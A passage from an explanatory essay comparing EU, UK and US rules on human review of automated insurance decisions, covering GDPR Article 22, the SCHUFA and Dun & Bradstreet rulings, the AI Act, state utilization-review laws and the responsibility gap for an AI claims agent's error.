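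Most price quotes probably fall outside Article 22 too. In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a price could have a significant effect if it was high enough to stop someone from buying. A quote that prevents a young driver from driving is therefore much more likely to qualify than a €12 overcharge.

When Article 22 does apply, the insurer may let software decide alone only under one of three exceptions:

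- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An insurer that relies on a contract or on consent must let the driver get a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. Software may use health data in such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a claim for whiplash is harder to automate than one for a dented door.

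The authorities interpret "necessary" in the contract exception strictly. Automation isn't necessary if a company could achieve the same thing effectively in a less intrusive way. They say an employer that gets tens of thousands of applications for one job might qualify. By that standard, an insurer with 50,000 claims in the week after a storm might justify automatic decisions, but one that refuses 40 claims a day would struggle to, since two handlers could review them.

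National law can allow more automation. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer decide a claim automatically if the decision grants the customer's request. It also covers decisions that apply binding fee scales for medical treatment, if the customer can have a human review any shortfall. German insurers therefore have a clear legal basis for paying claims automatically, but a much weaker one for refusing them.

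An insurer can't avoid Article 22 by having somebody click on each refusal. According to the authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023 to drivers Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic. If Cigna's doctors had worked in Europe, and in the way their former colleagues describe, their signatures would probably have been judged inadequate for the same reason.

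### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU rejected an argument by SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, that it only supplied credit scores and that the companies using them made the decisions (case C-634/21). Many insurers buy fraud scores from outside firms, which could make the same argument.

A lender had turned down a woman after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but treated the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

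The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to start, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation, and the lender would owe her one it couldn't give, because it didn't know how the agency had produced the score. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which a company can breach even if nobody complains.

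Suppose two insurers buy the same fraud score. One looks briefly at each claim that scores above 0.8 and refuses 97 of every 100. It draws strongly on the score, so the scoring firm has probably made an automated decision about each driver and needs an exception of its own. The other insurer investigates each of these claims and pays 85 of every 100, so the scoring firm probably hasn't made an automated decision about those drivers. The court set no percentage, so an insurer that refuses 60 of every 100 can't be sure whether it draws strongly on the score. Even the second insurer could have a problem if it automatically freezes payments while it investigates, because the freeze itself might be a significant decision.

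Applying the ruling to fraud scores is an inference, because SCHUFA's score predicted whether somebody would repay a new loan, whereas a fraud score concerns what a customer has already done under an existing policy. But paying a claim is part of carrying out a contract, and the gap in protection is the same, so the court would probably treat the two similarly.

The ruling matters less if the insurer produces the score itself, because one company is then responsible for both the score and the refusal. The ruling still gives the insurer a legal reason to count how often its staff decide against the score.

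### What the driver can ask to know

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this involves in February 2025, in a case about the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit as too poor.

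The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The company could, for example, tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

If the insurer gave our driver this kind of explanation, she would learn that an estimate of €1,900 rather than €7,900 would have given her a low fraud score, and she would see the mistake immediately. She couldn't tell from a list of the model's 40 variables that the software had misread one of them.

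Such explanations could also teach a fraudster how much to claim next time. Companies can object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but the court didn't let them decide this alone. They have to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. An insurer could presumably make a similar argument about fraud, though it would have a stronger case for withholding its exact threshold than for withholding the €7,900.

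The right has two weaknesses. First, it covers only automated decisions, so if a handler really decided the claim, the driver can't demand this explanation. She can still ask for a copy of her personal data, which would include the wrong estimate and normally the score. Second, the insurer has a month to answer, and can take up to two more months if the request is complex. A rental car at €45 a day would cost the driver €1,350 in the first 30 days.

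### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Many of these systems fall under the uses listed in Annex III, which treats the work of insurers, lenders and public agencies quite differently.

| Task | In Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Setting prices for motor or home insurance, or for groceries | No |
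| Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the credit entry exempts it |
| Granting, cutting or reclaiming public benefits | Yes, if a public authority uses the system or somebody uses it on the authority's behalf |
| Routing, checking or refusing motor and home claims | No entry names it |

The list of high-risk uses has no entry for insurance claims. Even for health insurance, it covers only risk assessment and pricing. A motor insurer still has to check each system, because a system used for claims may also do something on the list. If the insurer runs its own AI credit check before letting a driver pay her premium monthly, that part is high-risk. A fraud tool that tries to infer a caller's emotions from her voice is also high-risk, because emotion recognition has a separate entry.

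The Act also doesn't cover every automated system. It defines AI by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only applies rules written by people. An EU version of Robodebt would reclaim public benefits, which is a use on the list, but it might not count as AI if it only averaged a year's income. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't have this gap because it covers automated processing of any kind.

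A provider can also argue that a system on the list does only minor work, such as sorting documents. The Act allows this argument for narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision, but never for systems that profile people, which means using their data to evaluate or predict something about them. Pricing a person's health insurance nearly always involves profiling.

Having a human make the final decision doesn't take a system off the high-risk list either. The European Commission took this view in draft guidelines of May 2026, and it seems right. The Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so it would make little sense for that oversight to remove the requirement.

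The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The EU adopted amendments on 29 June 2026 that postponed the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers. AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* explains that the EU wanted the delay because standards and guidance were late and national authorities weren't ready.

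### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. It does not require a person to sign off on every output.

In the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended to 27 July 2026, only one paragraph requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match, with exceptions for police and border authorities. The article's wording makes it fairly clear that lawmakers chose not to require this kind of sign-off for other uses.

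For everything else, oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Here they are for a system that prices health insurance:

| What the overseer must be able to do | In health insurance pricing |
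|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the training data included few customers over 80, and watches their prices |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that a plausible price may still be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can tell a high expected cost from an uncertain estimate |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | She can set a different price |
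| Intervene or stop it safely | She can switch to last month's price list |

An analyst who compares thousands of quotes could meet these requirements without approving any single price. The second requirement looks weakest, because biased advice influenced professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment even after a warning.

Article 26 sets out what the deployer has to do, in this case the health insurer:

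- It must follow the provider's instructions.
- It must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- If it controls the data that go into the system, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must monitor the system, stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may pose a serious risk, and report serious incidents.
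- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- It must tell customers that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.
- It must cooperate with the authorities.

The duty to assign oversight comes closer than anything else in the Act to the conditions researchers set for an effective reviewer. An insurer that trains its overseers but punishes them for changing prices hasn't really given them authority. But the article sets no minimum time per case or minimum catch rate, so a company could satisfy an inspector with job descriptions and training certificates.

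Article 27 also requires life and health insurers to assess how such a pricing system would affect people's fundamental rights, and to describe how humans will oversee it, before they first use it. Under Article 86, people can ask how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made the decision. This would fill the gap in the GDPR's right to an explanation, but not for our driver, because motor claims aren't on the list of high-risk uses.

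### EIOPA's opinion on everything else

For motor and home insurers, the most relevant guidance comes from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors. In August 2025 it published an opinion on insurers' use of AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk.

EIOPA wrote the opinion to explain to supervisors how it thinks existing insurance law applies to AI. The opinion creates no new duties. The law already requires insurers to have effective governance and, when they sell policies, to act honestly and fairly in their customers' best interests. EIOPA wants insurers to assess how much harm a system could do and then choose measures in proportion. These include records, explanations, checks on data, and human oversight throughout the system's life. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy from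 others.

Under this approach, an insurer could let software route claims with light supervision but would need to do much more before letting it refuse them. The opinion leaves insurers plenty of freedom to decide what is proportionate. Its effect depends on whether national supervisors ask to see insurers' reasoning, and the driver can't enforce the opinion herself.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

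In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The existing text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The proposed text would instead state when companies may make such decisions. The three exceptions would become the permitted grounds, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

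That last change would matter most to insurers. Under the strict reading, the company that refuses 40 claims a day couldn't easily rely on the contract exception, because its handlers could do the work. Under the proposal, their ability to do it would no longer count against automation. The driver would keep her right to human intervention, but only if she asked for it after the refusal.

The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the change at first. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenschutz-Reform* that the Council's first draft, from February 2026, removed it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in *The Digital Omnibus* and described Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

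A modified version had returned by April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the second draft, describes a compromise that keeps the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. However, the preamble would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without software. The April draft dropped the Commission's new structure but kept most of what insurers would gain from it.

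It is less clear what happened to the proposed change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note on the fourth draft from June, lists many ways the text would simplify the GDPR, but Article 22 isn't among them. Negotiators may have dropped the change or thought it too small to mention.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes what the position would do about personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reports, but neither it nor SCL's summary mentions Article 22. An insurer that hopes to rely on the April wording should first check the Council's full text, document ST 14756/2026.

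The existing Article 22 still applies. The European Parliament has to settle its position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this should happen in February. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had wanted the Commission to study the likely effects first, and had other objections.

### Britain's new rules

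The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its own version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no *meaningful human involvement*, and defines a significant decision in much the same terms as the EU does. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It also prevents companies from basing solely automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes Parliament has approved in advance. Article 22C requires companies to tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect.

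A British insurer can therefore let software refuse a motor claim without showing that automation is necessary for the contract, but it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the driver's data.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explained the test of human involvement in draft guidance that it updated on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

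- assess the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

A person should be involved in every decision, and the company should keep a record of that involvement. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

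Decisions can therefore be solely automated even under arrangements that a company might call human oversight. For example, an insurer might send a refusal at five o'clock unless a handler stops it, and the handler might never open the file. Or the head of motor claims might write careful limits for an AI agent and audit a sample of its work. Both arrangements may still be lawful, and the audits may do more good than hurried sign-offs would. But the insurer has to treat the refusals as automated and offer the safeguards.

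The ICO says that being denied insurance can have a significant effect. Its example of a bank account frozen over suspected fraud suggests that freezing a claim payment after a high fraud score could also count. Dynamic pricing may count too, depending on how it affects people's choices. A company that can't reliably tell which customers a decision will affect significantly should apply the safeguards to all of them.

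The draft is more lenient about fixed rules. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the ICO considers the shop to have made the decision, even though a machine rejects the card. An insurer could say the same about a rule that refuses any loss below the deductible. This is reasonable when the rule is simple and the facts are certain. But a company could stretch the argument to cover a system like PxDx, which also compared claims with a list that people had drawn up. The ICO limits the argument to rules that don't evaluate personal information, but the final guidance would be more useful if the ICO specified how complicated a rule can become before it counts as evaluation.

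### One refused claim in two places

Say the insurer refuses our driver's claim because the misread estimate pushed her fraud score over its threshold. How the law treats the refusal depends on who handled the claim and where she lives.

| How the insurer refused | In the EU | In the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Software decided alone | Unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies | Lawful with safeguards and an ordinary legal basis |
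| A handler approved it in 24 seconds, looking only at the score | Probably still a solely automated decision | Probably still a solely automated decision |
| A handler read the file, had the power to pay, and refused | Article 22 doesn't apply | Articles 22A to 22D don't apply |
| Staff almost always followed an outside firm's score | The firm may have made the decision itself | Courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but needn't follow it |
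| Software decided alone, using medical records | Needs an exception, plus explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Needs explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest |

Oddly, in the third row, the driver has no right under these rules to a second human opinion if a conscientious handler makes a mistake. She has to use the insurer's complaints procedure, an ombudsman or a court, as she would have before insurers used software.

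The first row can make a large difference to wrongly refused customers. In the earlier example of 10,000 refusals a year, reviewing every refusal helped 180 of them, while relying on appeals helped only 12 if few people appealed. A British insurer can send its refusals automatically and wait for objections. An EU insurer can do the same if it qualifies for an exception, such as by showing that automation is necessary for its contracts. Otherwise, it has to review every refusal.

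So the two systems may differ less in practice than on paper, and the April wording, if it became law, would bring them closer. But people who have no contract with the company would still be clearly better protected in the EU. If another motorist says that our driver hit him and claims against her insurer, the insurer can't use the contract exception to let software refuse him, because he has no contract with it. A person has to take a real part in the decision unless he consents to an automated one or a law authorises it. In the UK, the insurer could refuse him automatically, as long as it gave him the same safeguards as its own customers.

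## What do American rules require?

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. Whether a person has to review an automated decision depends on the state, the industry and the outcome. State laws are most direct on health insurance, where several states now require a clinician to make or review any refusal of care on medical grounds. Motor insurers face looser rules. Companies that set prices with software may face disclosure, testing or filing requirements, but rarely need a person to approve each price.

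### Three rules that sound alike

The health insurance laws concern *utilization review*, in which an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary. It may do this before treatment, through prior authorization, or after the bill arrives. Lawmakers have written three different rules about AI's part in these decisions:

- *AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal.* The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) applies this rule to denying, delaying or changing care on medical grounds. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* has a similar rule for prior authorization, and expressly lets AI do the initial review.
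- *AI may not make the decision, even in part.* The Texas Legislature chose this wording in Senate Bill 815, which bars reviewers from using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". That means a finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental.
- *A clinician must review the case independently.* The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. It never mentions AI.

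California bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). A licensed clinician must make those decisions after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

The phrase "in whole or in part" causes some of the confusion. In California and Nebraska, it describes how far a refusal depends on medical necessity, and only the Texas phrase "wholly or partly" describes the software's share of the decision. California's law does not limit its ban to AI as the "sole means" of refusing care, although the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes it that way. The law does let software contribute, since it lists the information a tool must use.

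Maryland's ban is even broader as written. The codified text published by Counsel Stack prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying health care services, without limiting this to medical grounds. Yet the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) also makes insurers report whether they used AI "in making the adverse decision", so lawmakers presumably expected AI to keep contributing to these decisions.

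The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* explicitly allows AI to participate in decisions, but AI can't issue a refusal until a person has conducted a review with a clinical peer taking part. Indiana's law covers *downcoding*, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, report that AI can't be the sole basis for downcoding unless a health professional reviews the medical record.

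| Law | Who must decide or review | Outcomes covered | May AI contribute? | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician competent in the issue | Denying, delaying or changing care on medical grounds | Yes, but it can't take those steps itself | 1 January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | A person, since software may not decide | Finding care unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental | Not in making the finding, even partly | 1 September 2025, for plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026 |
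| Maryland HB 820 | A physician, or a panel with a physician on it | Denying, delaying or changing care | Apparently, but it can't take those steps itself | 1 October 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | For prior authorization, a physician, or a clinical peer if the requester isn't a physician | Denying, delaying or changing care on medical grounds | Yes, but not as the sole basis | 1 January 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Denying a claim or prior authorization on medical grounds | Yes, but the director can't rely on it alone | After 30 June 2026 |
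| Indiana HB 1271 | A health professional who reviews the record | Downcoding a claim | Yes, but not as the sole basis without that review | 1 July 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | A physician in a similar specialty, or a clinical peer if the requester isn't a physician | Denying, delaying or downgrading a prior authorization | Yes, but not as the sole basis | 1 July 2026; reviewer rules cover requests from 1 January 2027 |
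| Georgia SB 444 | A person, with a clinical peer taking part | Adverse determinations | Yes | 1 January 2027 |

### One refusal, signed in seconds

Suppose an American driver hurts her neck in a collision, and her doctor asks her health insurer to approve a scan. Software recommends refusing because it finds no record of the six weeks of physiotherapy the insurer expects first. The record is in her file, but it's a scanned letter the software can't read. One of the insurer's doctors signs the refusal after five seconds, without opening the file.

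If the only rule is that AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal, the insurer can argue that its doctor's judgement was a second basis. The driver has a good reply, because a doctor who read nothing had no judgement to add, but she would have to find out about the five seconds before she could make it. The AI clauses in Nebraska and Iowa also don't specify what else a refusal has to rest on.

The Texas wording is less favorable to the insurer. The software proposed the refusal and nobody considered anything else, so the software seems to have made the decision at least in part. The result would be less clear if the doctor had studied the file for ten minutes and agreed. Even then, the refusal might be illegal, because the act's definition of an automated system includes one that only suggests or recommends a result.

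The act probably allows a doctor to look at software's recommendation if she makes the decision herself. An earlier version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, also barred software from suggesting, recommending or assisting in a refusal, but lawmakers dropped those words. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* interprets the final act as requiring a qualified human reviewer to make the decision. The association backed the bill and had no reason to understate what it required.

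A doctor who signs a denial in five seconds without opening the patient's history most clearly violates California's rule, which requires her to consider that history. She probably violates Arizona's too, although it requires the medical director to review "the denial" without listing what she has to read. In Georgia, the answer depends largely on what it means for a clinical peer to participate, which could be anything from studying the whole file to answering one question about it from another reviewer.

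If the doctor opens the file and misses the letter, the refusal probably complies with the rules in all of these states. The rules set no minimum review time and don't require reviewers to catch a given share of errors. They also let the doctor see the software's recommendation before she forms her own view, which makes her more likely to anchor on it.

### What else the wording changes

The Texas act expressly lets insurers use algorithms for fraud detection and administrative support. If software flags the driver's bill as suspicious and the insurer holds the payment, the act may not protect her. Nobody has found her care unnecessary, so there may be no adverse determination for the act to govern.

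California, Nebraska, Maryland and Iowa restrict the use of AI to delay care as well as to deny it, so an insurer in those states could break the law by letting software leave her request in a slow queue. The Texas, Arizona and Georgia rules cover only refusals.

The laws also cover different kinds of software. Nebraska and Iowa restrict "artificial intelligence-based" algorithms, while California and Maryland also restrict any "algorithm, or other software tool". The broader phrase would be more likely to cover Cigna's PxDx, which compares codes with a list. Iowa's rule wouldn't cover PxDx even if PxDx counted as AI, because the rule applies only to prior authorization and PxDx handled bills for care patients had already received.

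Nebraska also bars companies that conduct reviews from earning more by issuing more denials, and from rewarding or penalising a reviewer for the number of denials she issues or upholds. This comes close to the researchers' condition that a reviewer should want to do the job properly. But it might not cover the pressure alleged at UnitedHealth, where the target was the length of a patient's stay.

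According to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, a separate Arizona law ended the requirement for the medical director to physically sign a refused prior authorization. The insurer still has to record which director was responsible. That seems a sensible trade, since a signature is weak evidence that anyone read the file. From January 2027, Iowa, by contrast, will require a signed statement of reasons. A bill in the Louisiana Legislature would have required the signature of a physician who had personally reviewed the medical record.

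Several of these laws changed considerably before they passed. An earlier version of Arizona's law banned using AI to deny claims on medical grounds. An earlier version of Georgia's only prevented AI from being the sole basis for a refusal, while the final version requires a human review first. News reports about a bill can therefore describe a rule that never became law.

### Cost, delay and denial rates

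Insurers have resisted broader rules. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) reports that industry representatives told a group of state legislators that a model law on AI in claims would be premature. The association represents doctors, who are in dispute with insurers over refusals.

The insurers' best argument is about cost. Prior authorization is partly meant to stop wasteful care, and the Kansas briefing cites a federal advisory commission's observation that it reduced costs without harming quality in some studies. If a doctor must properly review each refusal, many small refusals are no longer worthwhile.

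Cigna, for example, expected to save roughly $135 on each of 17,800 claims a year by refusing nerve-damage tests. If a careful review cost $300, reviewing them all would cost $5.3 million a year, and Cigna would do better to pay the claims. Some of those payments would go to patients whose tests were justified. If better software cut the cost of a careful review to $30, Cigna could review every claim and still save almost $1.9 million a year.

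The objection about delay is weaker, because these laws mostly leave software free to approve care at once. (California reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, which could be read to include approvals. But the same section restricts only who may deny or modify a request, and refers to approvals by health plan staff.)

Nebraska also treats a prior authorization request as approved if the insurer misses the deadline, which is 72 hours for urgent care and seven days for other care. However, the clock starts only when the insurer has all the information it needs, so software could delay the start indefinitely by repeatedly requesting more documents. California reduces this risk by limiting such requests to reasonably necessary information.

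It is hard to tell yet whether any of this has reduced denials. The Maryland Hospital Association's *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions MHA Comment Letter* (July 2026) complains of a continuing and significant increase in denials. But hospitals have money at stake, and the period the letter cites, 2019 to 2024, ended before Maryland's AI law took effect.

New state reporting rules should produce better data. In January 2026, Maryland insurers had to report their use of AI in adverse decisions for the first time, according to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions* schedules the state's 2026 report for December 2027. Washington State passed a similar law in 2026. Insurers there will have to report the percentage of prior authorization denials made with the help of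 AI, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

Those figures will show how often AI contributed to refusals. To find out whether the laws changed the number of refusals, researchers would have to compare similar insurers in states with and without the laws, before and after they took effect. An insurer might change its practices nationwide because of one large state's law, which would hide the effect.

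The effect may be small. Kwei, a Maryland insurance official, points out in the presentation *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials* that only physicians could make adverse decisions in the state long before the AI law. And in a survey by state insurance regulators, summarised in the Kansas briefing, only 12% of companies selling individual health cover were using or exploring AI to deny prior authorizations, compared with 68% for approvals. Insurers reported these figures themselves, though, and 71% were also using or exploring AI to manage care more generally, where it could influence refusals less directly.

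### What applies to a damaged car

The eight health insurance laws don't apply to other insurance claims, such as one for a dented door. For other insurers, the closest thing to a national standard is a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint organisation. In it, the NAIC asks insurers to have a programme for governing AI, control its risks, oversee systems they buy from others and be ready to show regulators the documents. Kwei counts 25 states that had adopted the bulletin by April 2026.

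The bulletin doesn't require a person to sign off. Under it, how strict an insurer's controls should be depends on several factors, including the possible harm to customers and how much people are involved in the final decision. As the American Medical Association notes, such bulletins aren't enforceable as law. They set out what regulators expect and remind insurers that older laws still apply to AI.

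Those older laws may protect a driver better than the bulletin does. Many states prohibit insurers from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation. An insurer might break that rule if it refused a claim because software had misread a repair estimate and nobody had called the garage, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

The NAIC is also testing a draft AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions for state examiners to ask insurers. Maryland is one of the pilot states. The tool could give the bulletin more force, depending on what examiners ask for. They would learn more from the spread of review times, the number of overrides and the share of planted errors that staff catch than from an assurance that a human reviews every refusal, which an insurer could easily give.

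### California's test and Colorado's law

California's privacy agency has written a general definition of human involvement, in regulations on automated decisions that companies must follow from January 2027. They apply when a company uses software to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she:

- knows how to interpret and use the software's output
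- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

This resembles the British regulator's draft guidance, and the doctor who signed after five seconds would fail the second requirement. A company without a qualifying reviewer has to tell people about the system beforehand, explain how it works if they ask, and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. California therefore allows automated refusals but gives companies a reason to offer either a real review or a real appeal.

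The regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. Earlier drafts also included insurance, but the final list does not. California's privacy law also exempts much of the financial and medical data that federal privacy laws already cover, so job applicants and tenants may benefit more than borrowers or patients.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. As signed, it gives people harmed by certain high-risk systems an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The governor asked lawmakers to reconsider parts of the law when he signed it. An attempt to amend it failed in the spring of 2025, and that August the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. A company should check the current text and start date before relying on the 2024 version.

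For a motor insurer, Colorado's separate insurance rules matter more. In November 2023, the state began requiring life insurers to report how they review AI models and outside data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and social media activity, and to set up a system for managing the risks. The Kansas briefing gives 15 October 2025 as the starting date for similar rules for health and motor insurers.

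### Rules for prices

American rules on prices mostly do not cover individual quotes. In many states, a motor insurer must file its rates or the rules behind them with the regulator, and in California it needs approval before using them. The usual legal standard is that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

This is much closer to checking the whole price list than to signing off each quote, and it makes sense for the same reason. An official can see from a filing that a rule would overcharge an entire neighbourhood, but not that a software fault adds 2% when the insurer applies an otherwise sound rule. So the insurer still has to compare the prices it charges with the ones it filed.

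Federal law also generally requires an insurer that charges a customer more because of a credit report to tell her so and name the agency that supplied the report. She can then correct a mistake in the report, though she may not learn how much the report raised her price.

Since November 2025, New York has required businesses that set prices by algorithm using customers' personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The law exempts insurers, so it doesn't apply to a car insurance quote.

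A shopper who sees the notice still doesn't know whether she is paying more than her neighbour, or which data affected her price. She might learn to ignore it, especially if every shop displays one. The law also covers only prices based on personal data. Instacart said its price tests were random, and if that is right, customers could have paid different prices for the same groceries without seeing any notice.

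### The federal rules

The most direct federal rule applies to Medicare Advantage, the privately run health plans at issue in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. Since January 2024, these plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. Plans may use algorithms to help, but a physician or other professional with relevant expertise has to review any refusal on medical grounds.

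Under this rule, an insurer can use a model to predict that a patient will need 20 days of rehabilitation, but it can't stop paying on day 20 just because of that prediction. Somebody has to consider whether this patient can manage at home. Like most of the state laws, the rule doesn't specify how long that review should take.

In November 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare also proposed requiring plans to provide services equitably, whether a person or an automated system makes the decision. The agency left this requirement out of the final rule in April 2025, but said it might regulate the subject later.

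Older federal laws also limit how many patients the state laws can help. Federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, apart from those on licensing and solvency. States also generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, and most Americans with insurance through their jobs are in such plans. For example, one Texan's employer might buy insurance, while her neighbour's employer pays its workers' claims itself and uses the same insurer only to process them. If both neighbours got identical refusals from the insurer, only the first could rely on the state's AI law.

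President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws more generally. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also required officials to identify burdensome state laws, threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a single national standard. It singled out Colorado's AI law for criticism.

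An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The government needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. State insurance rules are also hard to override, because Congress has left most insurance regulation to the states since 1945, and courts usually don't read a general federal law as displacing those rules unless Congress makes that clear.

Supporters of a national standard have a fair point about complexity, since a health insurer operating in all eight states in the table faces different definitions of AI, rules about delay and qualifications for reviewers. But it could meet most of these requirements by having a qualified clinician read the file before every refusal on medical grounds, and the cost would come more from those reviews than from the differences between states.

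The order didn't stop states from legislating. Six states, including Alabama, Indiana, Utah and Georgia, enacted laws on health insurers' use of AI between March and May 2026, according to Silverboard and colleagues. They wrote in May that Congress had not passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare.

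## Who answers when nobody signed off?

Suppose the claims agent misreads our driver's repair estimate, emails her for a new one and closes her file when she hasn't replied in two weeks. No person signed off on this. She pays the garage €1,900 herself and has already spent €630 on a rental car, so the mistake costs her €2,530. When she complains, everyone involved offers a defence.

| Who | Part in the closed file | Defence |
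|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Works on the files that the agent hands over | The agent never handed this one over |
| Head of motor claims | Set the agent's limits | She required a sign-off for refusals and didn't think of closed files |
| Board | Approved the agent to cut costs | The managers said it was safe |
| Insurer (deployer) | Uses the agent and owes her the money | It bought a system that had passed its tests |
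| Software firm (provider) | Built the agent that misread the estimate | It had warned that blurred photos need checking |
| AI company | Supplies the model inside the agent | It has never heard of this insurer |

All of these statements could be true, which is why philosophers and lawyers have argued for years about whom to hold responsible.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* in 2004. Traditionally, a manufacturer answers for a defective product, and an operator answers for what she does with a working one. Matthias argued that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, so nobody has the control that would make blame fair. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his view, society must either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for what they do.

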